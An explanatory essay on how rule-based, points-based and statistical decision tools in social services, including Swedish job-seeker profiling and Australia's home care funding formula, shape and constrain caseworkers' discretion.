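# Decision-support systems in social services and the discretion of professionals

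## Decisions in social services and the discretion of caseworkers

Social services are the part of the welfare state that deals with people individually. They include child protection, care for older and disabled people, and cash benefits for those who cannot support themselves. Parliaments set the general rules and budgets, but caseworkers have usually applied them to particular families. A caseworker is a social worker, care assessor or benefit officer who talks to the people involved, reads the file and decides. Since the 1960s agencies have given more and more of this work to computers, first printing and filing, then calculation, and later estimating risk. Scholars of public administration disagree about how much choice the software leaves to caseworkers and how much they should have.

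### Three typical decisions

Suppose a neighbour rings to report shouting, slamming doors and children who have cried for three days. A caseworker must decide whether anyone should investigate. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a British government blog post, describes this work through an imaginary London social worker called Molly, who has little time and incomplete information. She judges how reliable the caller is, whether the noise points to danger or to an ordinary bad week, and which mistake would be worse. A needless investigation frightens a family and takes hours away from other children, while a missed one can leave a child with a violent parent. The law may give caseworkers little guidance. Kvakic and Larsson (2024) point out in *Caseworkers on the digital streets* that Norway's Child Welfare Act sets time limits for assessing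 a case, but that there are few national guidelines on how to investigate or where to look for information.

A care assessor deciding how much home care to fund must first work out why the person needs help. An older man who has stopped cooking may have arthritis, be grieving or have a broken cooker, and each calls for different help. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris quote British government guidance from 1991, which told assessors that the same apparent need can have many causes and that they must define the need after weighing everyone's views. The assessor then has to estimate how much the man's daughter can reasonably do and how many hours of paid help would make up the rest, and decide whether he meets the agency's eligibility criteria. Those criteria can be loose. One set from the 1990s, for places in residential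 homes, covered people who "normally require help".

When a benefit officer considers stopping a payment, records can settle much of the question, such as whether the claimant's income has risen above the limit. But no register shows whether a person is employable, an example Bovens and Zouridis (2002) give in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. A mismatch between what a claimant declared and what the tax office has on file may be fraud or an honest mistake, and somebody has to decide which before the payment stops.

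In each of these decisions, a caseworker considers facts about a person, interprets the wording of a rule, and often predicts what will happen if the agency does nothing.

### What discretion is

Discretion is a worker's authority and practical ability to choose between permitted decisions in an individual case. The definition includes both because lawyers and sociologists have used the word differently. Hupe (2013) explains in *Dimensions of Discretion* that lawyers treat discretion as delegated authority, in which a rule-maker sets limits and lets an official choose within them. Sociologists focus on freedom of judgement, meaning what a worker can actually do when she faces a client and no superior is watching. Evans, in *Social Services*, quotes a sociological definition, under which an officer has discretion wherever the "effective limits" on the officer's power leave a free choice, including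 the choice to do nothing.

Discretion always has limits. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Evans and Harris cite, compared it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because a ring of restriction surrounds it. Discretion can be narrow, as when an official must use judgement to apply a standard someone else has set, or wide, as when she also chooses the standard.

Caseworkers can also have formal authority over a decision but little practical ability to influence it, or the reverse. Bovens and Zouridis found that by the early 1980s the Dutch officials who awarded student grants were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. British care assessors in the 1990s had more practical influence than formal authority. Researchers found that one local authority had placed a surprisingly large number of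 older people in its "high need" class, and suggested that tight criteria gave assessors an incentive to do this, since only that class was sure of a service. No rule permitted this, but the assessors could do it because they filled in the form. An agency can therefore remove most of a caseworker's discretion by changing the screen she works with, even if it leaves her legal powers untouched.

### Why rules leave choices to front-line staff

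The standard explanation of where caseworkers' discretion comes from is that of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky (1969) first set out the theory in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, and developed it in a 1980 book. He defines a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion in doing so, such as a teacher, police officer, judge or social worker.

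Lipsky argues, as Evans and Harris set out in detail, that people's troubles vary too much for anyone to write down the right response in advance. Politicians also often give agencies vague or contradictory goals, sometimes through neglect and sometimes because the public wants incompatible things. A rule that sums up such goals in a sentence still needs someone to interpret it.

Caseworkers also exercise discretion because resources are scarce. Demand for public services has no natural limit, so an agency that gets more money tends to serve more people rather than serve the same people better, and caseloads stay high. A caseworker who cannot give every family the attention that the rules assume has to ration her time using routines and rules of thumb. Her managers can do little about this because much of the work happens in private, good service is hard to measure, and most of what they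 know about a case is what she chose to write down. They often tolerate the shortcuts because the office could not function without them.

Lipsky concluded that the routines of front-line staff "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On his account, these staff at best find ways to process large numbers of people fairly, and at worst fall back on favouritism and stereotypes.

### From street level to system level

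Bovens and Zouridis described how computers change the bureaucracy Lipsky portrayed, using a sequence of three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle every case, and computers, if used, store data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through electronic forms and fixed templates, and software does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an ordinary case. Staff design and maintain the system, run the help desk, or deal with people who object.

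Their main example is the Dutch student grant. In its early decades, officials knew many applicants personally and had wide discretion. They guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. Once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

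The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Standardisation then spread to the earlier steps of the process. To print decisions from a template, the agency had to sort them into standard categories, which required a standard assessment. The standard assessment determined exactly which information was needed, so the agency could standardise data collection too. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 wrote the assessment into law in great detail. Clerks now typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. From about 1996, applicants began to enter their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records, so the typists' jobs began to disappear as well.

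Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who wrote the software rather than disappearing. These designers had to choose definitions, give vague terms an exact meaning and decide which databases to connect. Their choices could be wrong in law. An administrative court, for example, rejected their reading of the rules on students' travel expenses. A designer's choice also differs in kind from a caseworker's, because the designer settles thousands of cases at once without seeing any of them. Bovens and Zouridis call building such systems a form of legislation and want parliaments to supervise it accordingly.

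They also limited the claim to "decision-making factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. It works best where the law has an if/then structure that a programmer can turn into a decision tree, and much less well where the law lists interests for an official to weigh. They left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Two decades later, in *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) restated the theory with more confidence about tax and benefits. They made "no claims" about social work, schools or courts, though they saw some of the same trends there. They also reported research that is in tension with the idea of a complete transfer of discretion. Jorna and Wagenaar, studying two Dutch cases, concluded that staff in system-level bureaucracies kept room for interpretation and that the software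 merely hid it.

The restriction to if/then law limits automation less than it seems to, because governments can rewrite the law to fit. In 2018, Denmark reached an agreement to make new legislation "digital-ready" by replacing subjective criteria with objective ones wherever possible, so that computers could manage more of the casework (Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt, 2020, *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*).

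Evans and Harris's 2004 article responds to writers on British social work, though readers often set it against the Dutch account. Its main target is David Howe, who had argued in 1991 that managers, statutes and budgets now determined everything a social worker did except her style. Evans and Harris reply first that style matters, because once an older person qualifies for a residential home, she may care most about which home it is. Their second and deeper point is that more rules can create more discretion. If someone with a mental illness refuses to go into hospital, for example, a social worker might read this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which brings in the Mental Health Act, or as a demand for support at home, which brings in the law on community care. Each new rule gives the social worker another one to choose from and another text to interpret.

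They add that vague policies can suit politicians and senior managers, who can leave the hard choices to front-line staff, distance themselves from the rationing, and blame a caseworker when something goes wrong. Staff also have reason to pretend that the rules leave them no choice, because it is unpleasant to decide which of several equally needy people gets nothing.

The paradox of multiplying rules depends on people interpreting texts, so it holds for manuals and guidance but not for a fully automated calculation. In that case, somebody has already chosen which statute the program applies. Even for manuals, the evidence is mixed. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, a review that draws mainly on studies of teachers and social workers, concludes that professionals' capacity to make their own rules had become much less influential than in Lipsky's day.

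In child welfare, however, digital tools can increase discretion. Kvakic and Larsson held focus groups with 26 Norwegian caseworkers in 2019 and 2020 and found several ways in which technology had increased the need for judgement. Caseworkers had become easier to reach, could gather more information, and had to decide whether private material they found online was admissible in a case. The study concerns phones, search engines and social media rather than software that scores families, and it relies on caseworkers' accounts of their own work. Still, it supports the view that Bovens and Zouridis are right about grant offices and Evans and Harris about social work teams, which leaves open what happens when an agency brings the methods of a grant office into a social work team.

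### Three kinds of tool

That depends in part on the tool. Agencies use three main kinds, and each takes over a different piece of the caseworker's judgement.

A rule-based system applies conditions and formulas that people have written. For Dutch child benefit, for example, the municipality registers a birth and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for the parents to check. The program then calculates the entitlement and changes the amount when the child turns six or twelve or when another child arrives. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the computer made 77 per cent of these decisions in 2014, and civil servants made the rest, such as those with an international element. A rule-based program does not estimate or predict, and it always produces the same result from the same data. An expert can in principle trace the reasons for that result, although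 Zouridis and colleagues found the rules in old, much-patched systems almost impossible to isolate.

A caseworker using a points-based form still meets the service user, but she records what she finds as answers to fixed questions, each worth a number of points. A form might give two points for needing help to wash and three for being unsafe alone at night. The total then places the person in a priority band or fixes a budget. The caseworker still uses her judgement to choose the answers, but whoever designed the form decided how many points each one carries. One British authority in the 1990s used a matrix of risks and needs in this way, and its managers worried that staff would inflate the scores. An audit of 307 cases found high consistency. Evans and Harris doubt that this rules out inflated scores, since staff may have been bending the rules consistently, but they acknowledge that they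 have only anecdotal evidence for that suspicion.

A statistical model gets its weights from past cases. Its builders take old administrative records, choose an outcome to predict, such as a child's removal from home within two years, and use a computer to find which combinations of recorded facts tended to precede it. The model then calculates a risk score from a new family's record. If the outcome followed in eight out of a hundred past cases with similar records, a well-calibrated model will put the new family's risk at about 8 per cent. The score describes a group of similar families and cannot identify which of them will experience the outcome. It also cannot reflect anything that nobody entered in the records. The choice of outcome matters just as much, because a removal is an agency's action, which is not quite the same as harm to a child.

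The same kind of tool can bind caseworkers to different degrees, since an agency can treat a points total as a suggestion or as the final decision. A caseworker who is free to reject the result can make two opposite errors. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard the output because it comes from a machine, even when it would improve the decision.

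Supporting Families uses invented examples about a caseworker named Molly to illustrate two errors, relying too heavily on a tool and ignoring it. In one example, she hears of a child who has had bruises for three weeks, sees a low risk rating, and closes the case despite her misgivings. In another, she ignores the tool because she trusts her fifteen years of experience. Research on Dutch agencies, which Bovens and Zouridis cite in a footnote, suggests that the first error also happens in practice. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them, and most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

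### The case for standardisation and the case for discretion

One argument for standardising decisions is that similar people get different treatment. Critics of Norwegian child welfare have complained that municipalities assess and decide similar cases differently. A British study cited by Evans and Harris found that three social work teams in one local authority had no common approach even to deciding who should get an assessment. Some of this variation reflects prejudice. The official who reduced a girl's grant because she could sew was exercising discretion as defined above. A program cannot reduce a grant for that reason if it doesn't record whether applicants can sew. Zouridis and colleagues count fairness as well as speed among the gains of automation in large agencies, though the fairness argument is strongest for calculations from written rules, because a statistical model can pick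 up old prejudices from the records it is trained on.

The other main support comes from psychology. Since the 1950s researchers have compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in her head, with actuarial prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed the early comparisons and found that the formula usually did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

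Formulas have a modest but very consistent advantage over experts in prediction, and defenders of professional judgement should not dismiss it. The comparisons test how well each predicts a defined outcome that researchers can check. They do not establish whether a caseworker decides better with a score on her screen than without one, or whether the investigation that follows a high score helps the child. Greater predictive accuracy also could not settle how many hours of home care a frail person ought to get, which is a question about what the public owes him. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an American risk score for child protection, accept that actuarial tools predict maltreatment better than clinical judgement alone, but write that such tools should not replace that judgement.

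Their reason is that forms and records leave things out. In another of the blog's examples, the tool rates a child as low risk, but Molly telephones the mother, finds her wildly erratic, suspects an acute psychosis and escalates the case. A model is unlikely to catch something so rare. But the freedom to override the tool also leads to bad decisions. Molly escalates the case of the shouting parents, despite a low rating, because that morning she heard about a child who died after a similar report. The two overrides look identical from the outside. An agency that wants overrides like the first has to accept some like the second, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each occurs, which needs to be measured.

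Another defence of discretion is that caseworkers have to serve conflicting aims. British community care policy in the 1990s promised service users more choice but was also meant to hold down spending. In 1992 the Chief Inspector of Social Services told local authorities to assess need rigorously, but to be careful about recording needs that they would not meet. Norwegian caseworkers have to both help parents and police them. A formula can deal with such conflicts only if someone sets a single trade-off for everyone in advance, whereas a caseworker can balance the aims differently for different families. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because if politicians leave aims vague to avoid blame, as Evans and Harris suspect, a published formula at least lets voters see the rationing.

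Finally, caseworkers learn things through their relationship with the service user that they could not learn otherwise. A parent who trusts the caseworker may admit to drinking, but has good reason to keep quiet if they think every answer counts towards a score. The old Dutch grant officials sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Familiarity can also disadvantage the service user, as it did the student with the car.

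Petersen and colleagues studied Danish child protection and found that social workers reached decisions by consulting one another and drawing on shared skill, not by acting alone on a whim. They argue that the Danish plans for automation rest on a myth about how discretion works. Hupe similarly quotes an employee of a French welfare office who says that when staff are unsure about a file, they ask each other what they would do before anyone goes to a manager. Consultation is a fair answer to the charge that decisions are arbitrary, but a weaker answer to the complaint that they vary from place to place, since colleagues who consult only each other may settle into a local habit.

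## How advisory tools differ from tools that decide

How much discretion a caseworker keeps when using a decision-support tool depends mainly on the rule that ties the tool's output to the decision, and much less on how complex the software is. Many public employment services, for example, use software to estimate who is likely to stay out of work for a long time. In Australia, staff enter a jobseeker's answers to a questionnaire into a program called the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, and the resulting estimate largely determines how much support the person can get. The Flemish and Portuguese services use more complex models that also mine data on job vacancies, but they leave advisers more discretion by letting them override the result. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes all three systems.

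The Swedish Public Employment Service uses a neural network that it trained on 1.1 million past profiles. Even experts struggle to interpret this type of model. The service had also tried a simple linear model, which adds up weighted factors. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* reports that the linear model was 66 per cent accurate and the neural network 68 per cent (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024). Caseworkers would have had the same permission to reject the result if the service had installed the linear model and kept its approval procedures.

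Caseworkers might find it easier to argue with an advisory tool when they can see how it reaches its result. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables, which gives jobseekers who doubt they will find work an 83 per cent risk of unemployment regardless of the other variables. A caseworker can see that rule and explain why it does not fit a particular jobseeker. In Sweden, some staff who spoke to Berman and colleagues in 2021 called their tool a black box.

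The rule can be written as a formula:

d = g(s, h)

An agency reaches a decision by combining a tool's output with a caseworker's own judgement. The tool is advisory if the caseworker's judgement can change the decision while the output stays the same. The output is binding if the decision follows it whatever the caseworker thinks. For example, if two caseworkers see the same output for the same person and disagree about what to do, but the person would get the same result from either, the output is binding.

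The Swedish service comes close to meeting the conditions of this test. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so different caseworkers see similar people. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The share of jobseekers whom a caseworker left to look for work on their own ranged from 71 to 97 per cent. Some of that spread is chance, but caseworkers' habits also carried over from case to case. If a caseworker had departed from the tool's output ten percentage points more often than a colleague in her other cases, she was about four points more likely to do so in the next. The decision therefore varied with the caseworker, and the tool was at least partly advisory.

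### Five degrees of control

Agencies' arrangements for using decision-support tools range from advice to automation. They fall into roughly five degrees, according to what a caseworker has to do to reach a decision that differs from the tool's output.

At the first degree, the tool only supplies information, such as records or a score. It proposes nothing, so officials have nothing to override. Huynh (2025) interviewed officials in Estonia and Denmark for *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* and found that technology in social services mainly helped to gather and provide information, while people did the assessing and planning. Tools that make predictions can also belong to this degree. Dutch officials who look for illegally rented homes receive a risk score and then decide for themselves whether to investigate.

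The second degree is a recommendation. The tool proposes a particular decision, and the caseworker accepts or rejects it without any further step. The Flemish and Portuguese profiles work like this. The caseworker remains free to disagree, but she starts with a proposal instead of a blank form. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026), a review of 21 studies, reports that Portuguese advisers sometimes accepted the result only to justify a decision or to meet a requirement.

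At the third degree, the output is a default that stands unless the caseworker writes down her reasons for changing it or persuades someone else to approve the change. She can still reject it, but doing so takes time and draws attention to her. She will usually let the output stand if it differs only slightly from her own judgment, because only a large difference will seem worth the trouble.

The Swedish tool mostly worked this way in 2022. It sorted people into independent job search, job search assistance from a private contractor, or more intensive support. A caseworker who wanted to move someone into job search assistance against the tool's output needed a committee's approval. To move someone out of it, she had to record a reason. She could make other changes without doing either. How much the tool constrained her therefore depended on the change she wanted to make, which fits its main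 purpose of controlling access to the contractors.

At the fourth degree, professionals must follow the output unless a listed exception applies. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument belongs at about this point, since it "largely" determines support. The country's home care assessment tool is stricter, because assessors cannot change its result. Under one exception in the Swedish guidelines, a caseworker should not offer a jobseeker the contractors' programme if he says that his unemployment will end within three months, whatever the system recommends. She applies this exception by checking a fact, without using her own judgement. An exception for "special circumstances" would return much more discretion to her, because she would have to decide which circumstances are special.

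At the fifth degree, no caseworker takes part, and d equals s. In Finland, software determines some of the statements that employment authorities issue when a person claims unemployment benefit. The KEHA Centre, the state agency that runs the procedure, cites a legal basis for it and says it has tested the procedure and appointed people to be responsible for it. Some Swedish municipalities have also automated parts of social assistance.

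The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) examined automated decisions in three agencies, including decisions on parental benefit. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and somewhat improved legal certainty, but that the agencies did far too little to check whether the decisions were correct. This weakness matters most at the fifth degree, because no caseworker is there to notice a mistake.

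### How officials and researchers classify the tools

Officials and researchers often sort such systems by criteria other than the decision rule, commonly by technology. Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025) states that Swedish authorities make no fully automated decisions with AI, and that profiling at the employment service comes closest. Yet auditors had examined automated decisions on parental benefit five years earlier. The claim can be true only if "AI" excludes ordinary rule-based software, but the article elsewhere counts such software as AI. The employment tool leaves the formal decision to a caseworker.

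Other classifications group all degrees of automation together. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* was the first attempt to list such systems across the Australian state of New South Wales. It identified 275, and IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* reports that 46 of the 77 state departments and agencies that answered the survey used or planned to use them. But the definition, which FST Media quotes, covers any "fully or partially automated technical system". The total therefore doesn't separate tools that suggest a decision from tools that make one, so it shows how widespread automation is but not how much discretion is left.

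Putri and Syahrina use a scale by the researcher Boos that is closer to the five degrees. In a "preparing" system the algorithm supplies information. In a "suggesting" system a person must approve or override its recommendation. An "offloading" system acts unless a person intervenes, and a "superseding" system acts alone. The scale is sensible, but their review gives each sector one label, which conceals that two agencies in the same sector can use different rules. They class employment services as "offloading", largely because of Sweden and Poland, although Portuguese advisers kept most of their discretion. They class social welfare as "suggesting", although their cases include Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued debt notices with no human oversight.

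The front-line officials Huynh interviewed described their tools differently depending on their area of work. Those in cash benefits said that systems supported or partly handled eligibility checks, and they were open to more automation as long as people kept oversight. Those in social services saw technology as support and wanted it to remain so. These perceptions, from two highly digital countries, help show what staff will accept but are less useful for placing a tool, since "partly handled" could describe anything from the second degree to the fourth.

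Organisations can also be mistaken about whether their own systems advise or decide. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the regulator concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A welfare agency could easily make the same mistake if it counts every click by an employee as a human decision.

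### How to tell the degree from documents and data

Working out the degree from evidence is therefore safer than accepting the agency's label. The first question is who has legal authority to decide. If the law allows only an official to decide, the fifth degree is unlawful, but the third and fourth may not be. Sometimes nobody has checked what the law allows. Brookes, in *Automated decisioning sweeps across NSW govt*, reports that the Ombudsman warned of missing legal advice about the systems it found. The statute also may not show what the tool does. Poland's employment service scored people on criteria that were not in the legislation, such as why they had registered and whether they would commute long distances.

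What caseworkers can see and do in a system often shows more clearly than the law whether it advises or decides. It matters whether they see a score or only a category, whether they can enter a different decision, and who writes the letter. Swedish caseworkers see the category and a ranked list of the ten most important factors, but not the estimated chance of finding work. Berman and colleagues point out that two long-term unemployed people with estimated chances of 5 and 45 per cent would both appear as "too far" from the job market, although the second is just short of the threshold for help. A caseworker who knew the estimates might well contest only the second result. The system also drafts the explanation sent to the jobseeker, and the service instructs caseworkers not to change the wording.

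Approval procedures show how hard it is for a professional to depart from a tool's recommendation. A manual might require a form, a supervisor's signature or a committee meeting, and may require them only for departures in one direction. How long approval takes and how often the supervisor refuses also matter, because a right of appeal is of little use if the committee never agrees.

Finally, to measure overrides, an evaluator needs agency records of both the tool's output and the final decision for every case, and preferably the reason for any difference. *Prediction versus discretion*, a description of the Swedish research project by IFAU, the government institute that evaluates labour market policy, lists scores, recommendations, decisions and stated reasons among the project's data. Even so, Rambjer found no single variable for the caseworker's decision and had to infer it, partly from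 whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a caseworker sent someone to intensive support but that person started late, the case could therefore look like an override. How managers use the figures also matters, because caseworkers will soon stop overriding a tool if each override counts against them.

### Why the override rate can mislead

A caseworker overrides the tool by replacing its output with a different decision, and the override rate is the share of all cases in which this happens. Agencies and critics both cite this rate. A low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that staff approve its output without scrutiny, and the rate alone is not enough to support either conclusion.

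Suppose that two offices use the same tool and each overrides 6 of 1,000 outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs that caseworkers thought wrong | 120 | 10 |
| Share of those that they overrode | 5% | 60% |
| Overrides | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Outputs that they accepted against their own judgement | 114 | 4 |

The override rate is the share of outputs with which caseworkers disagree multiplied by the share of those disagreements on which they act. It is 0.6 per cent in both Office A and Office B. In Office A, caseworkers disagree with 12 per cent of outputs but act on only 5 per cent of those disagreements. They approved 114 decisions that they believed to be wrong, so the tool is close to binding in practice, regardless of its formal status. In Office B, caseworkers disagree with only 1 per cent of outputs and act on 60 per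 cent of those disagreements.

Automation bias could also explain why Office B's caseworkers disagree with the tool so rarely, so their low rate of disagreement is not necessarily a good sign. An evaluator could check by having them record a decision in a sample of cases before they see the tool's output. This would provide h separately from s, which ordinary administrative records almost never do.

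Putri and Syahrina report that Polish caseworkers overrode their profiling tool in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, and conclude that the caseworkers' formal authority did not give them practical power. They may be right, given what the studies they reviewed found about how the system worked, but the percentage alone is equally consistent with Office A and Office B.

Comparing totals can also hide how often caseworkers override a tool. Rambjer puts the average deviation rate among Swedish caseworkers at 13.5 per cent. If they had followed the tool strictly, 91 per cent of jobseekers would have searched for work on their own, but 87.4 per cent did. These totals differ by only 3.6 percentage points because caseworkers moved people in both directions. The figures imply that they moved roughly eight or nine in every hundred jobseekers into programmes and about five out of them.

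The override rate also does not measure whether the overrides were good. Rambjer found that only 20 per cent of Swedish caseworkers did better than the tool at reserving programmes for the people least likely to find work on their own. But when caseworkers took people out of job search assistance because they thought them likely to find work, those people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than a benchmark of 55.6 per cent. Only 47 caseworkers gave that reason, and they may not have been typical, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it indicates that a single rate can include both well-founded and poor overrides.

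### Queues, gates and inputs

Some tools, such as scores that only order a queue, are hard to classify as advisory or deciding because their output is not a decision about a service in the ordinary sense. If an office receives 300 referrals a month and has the staff to examine all of them, the score affects how long each family waits. If the staff can examine only 200, the ranking determines which 100 go unexamined, even though nobody set a threshold. The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI preselected cases by risk profile, so officials no longer chose whom to investigate.

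A score that sets the order of cases in a queue remains advisory if caseworkers can see the bottom of the list and move a case up. Otherwise it is binding for anyone the office never reaches. Even a delay can harm a child in danger, which is a reason not to treat queue scores as purely administrative. The law may also treat them as more than administrative. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ICO's draft guidance interprets "decision" broadly.

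Other tools decide who gets a human assessment. The Swedish employment service has rated companies that apply for money to hire long-term unemployed people. According to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, a green rating meant the company was eligible, red meant it was not, and yellow sent the application to a person to check. Considine and colleagues examined Australia's online employment service as the government prepared to introduce it. The service was to keep human advisers for jobseekers with the most complex problems and leave the rest to use an app.

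The official who handles a yellow application, or the adviser who meets a jobseeker with complex problems, may have wide discretion. But the sorting is binding on everyone else, because no caseworker exercises judgement in their cases. While advisers soon notice people who did not need to see them, the sorting makes the opposite error hard to detect, because they never meet the people who needed an adviser but got the app instead.

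The hardest case is a worker who must follow the tool's output but enters the facts that determine it. By the test above, the output is binding, since she cannot change the decision once the output is fixed. Yet she may be able to change the output by changing what she enters. British care assessors may have filled their "high need" class in this way. Putri and Syahrina describe how some American caseworkers altered the scores they entered into CANS, a child welfare scoring tool, to increase payments to foster carers.

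Changing a tool's inputs can be legitimate. Swedish caseworkers may correct a jobseeker's details during the meeting and run the program again, which helps people whose experience is missing from the record. But control of the inputs is a poor substitute for control of the result. A caseworker who thinks the formula gives the wrong answer from the right facts can only enter different facts, which may mean falsifying the record. She cannot raise a consideration for which the form has no field. Her disagreement also goes unrecorded because the output and the decision match, so an office where every caseworker changed answers to get a different result would report an override rate of zero. If the agency keeps the weights secret, she cannot reliably change the result even this way, because she cannot know which answer would affect it.

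## A formula assessors cannot change: home care in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, home care assessors in Australia have had to accept the funding class that a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) calculates, even if they think it is wrong. The assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers, which the program uses to calculate the class. The class fixes how much the person can spend under Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for cleaning, personal care, nursing and other services to help people keep living at home. About 1.1 million older Australians use the home support system, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

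A trained assessor conducts the interview, and an official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. Only the step from the interview answers to the funding is automatic, so the case shows fairly clearly what happens when an agency takes that one step away from its professionals.

In February 2021, a Royal Commission on aged care recommended that the government replace several overlapping programmes and assessment schemes with one of each. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing developed the assessment tool, the IAT, in response. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. In October 2025, just before the new system took effect, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

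### From answers to a funding class

Most of the formula is in the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, signed that September. The program first turns the assessor's answers into two scores. The functional independence score goes up to 48, and a low score means the person can do little without help. The needs met score goes up to 36 and reflects how well the person's existing help covers their needs.

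The program also works out whether the person has "significant compounding factors". It draws on six groups of questions, about cognition and medical conditions, social life, bladder and bowels, the person's carer, psychological state, and physical health and frailty. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information, the factors are meant to pick out people whose situation is more complex than that of others with similar scores. The program computes them with regression equations, in which the weight of each answer comes from past cases.

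Section 81-10 of the Rules then assigns a class. The lowest result is the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (CHSP), which offers basic help outside the eight Support at Home classes.

| Functional independence score | Needs met score | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | 1 |
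| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

If CHSP counts as class 0, everything below the top two rows fits a short formula:

class = b(F, M) + C

Here b is the class that follows from the functional independence score F and the needs met score M, and C is 1 if the compounding factors are significant and 0 otherwise. Together, the questions about dementia, depression, incontinence and an exhausted carer can therefore add at most one class, apart from any effect they have on the two scores. Someone who barely meets the threshold for "significant" gets the same increase as someone far above it.

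The needs met score builds a policy choice into the formula. Suppose two women both score 20 for functional independence and neither has significant compounding factors. One has a daughter who comes every day, which gives her a needs met score of 30 and puts her in class 5. The other has nobody, so her needs met score is 20 and she is in class 7. There is a good case for this, since public money goes to people who have no other help. But the daughter's work also reduces her mother's budget, and an assessor who thinks the daughter is close to giving up can convey this only through the answers about the carer.

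Dutch researchers have called the design of such systems a form of legislation. This is almost literally true here, because the score bands are law, although the regression equations are not. An official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the third, and that the government had done the same with its funding formula for residential care. Anyone with a copy of the Rules and a person's two scores could therefore narrow the result to two adjacent classes, but could not work out which was right.

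### What a class is worth

Each class has a quarterly budget. At the rates in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025), class 3 came to $21,965.70 a year and class 4 to $29,696.40, a difference of $7,730.70. The department takes 10 per cent of every budget to pay for care management, which leaves about $6,958 of the difference for services. If an hour of help costs $100, that pays for about 70 hours a year, or 80 minutes a week. For someone who needs help showering, this could mean one or two more showers a week.

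The funding amounts have risen since November 2025. Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a care provider's guide, notes that the government indexes them every July, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home* announces a further increase in subsidy rates from 1 October 2026 to cover a pay rise for nurses. The November 2025 amounts, which ranged from $10,731 a year in class 1 to $78,106 in class 8, still give a fair idea of the gaps between classes.

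Some of those gaps result from a one-point difference in a score. A man with significant compounding factors and a needs met score of 22 is in class 5, with $39,697 a year, if his functional independence score is 25. If it is 24, he is in class 8, with $78,106, nearly twice as much. Any system of bands has cutoffs, and most people will not be right at this one, but an assessor who hesitates between two answers about how well someone gets out of a chair may be deciding about $38,000 a year without knowing it.

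This complicates the department's main argument for the algorithm, which is consistency. Its officials say that people with similar characteristics and needs will receive the same funding. The formula always assigns identical answers to the same class, but two assessors who visit the same person may record different answers, and near the edge of a band a small disagreement can make a large difference in funding. Before November 2025, an assessor who noticed an odd result could change it.

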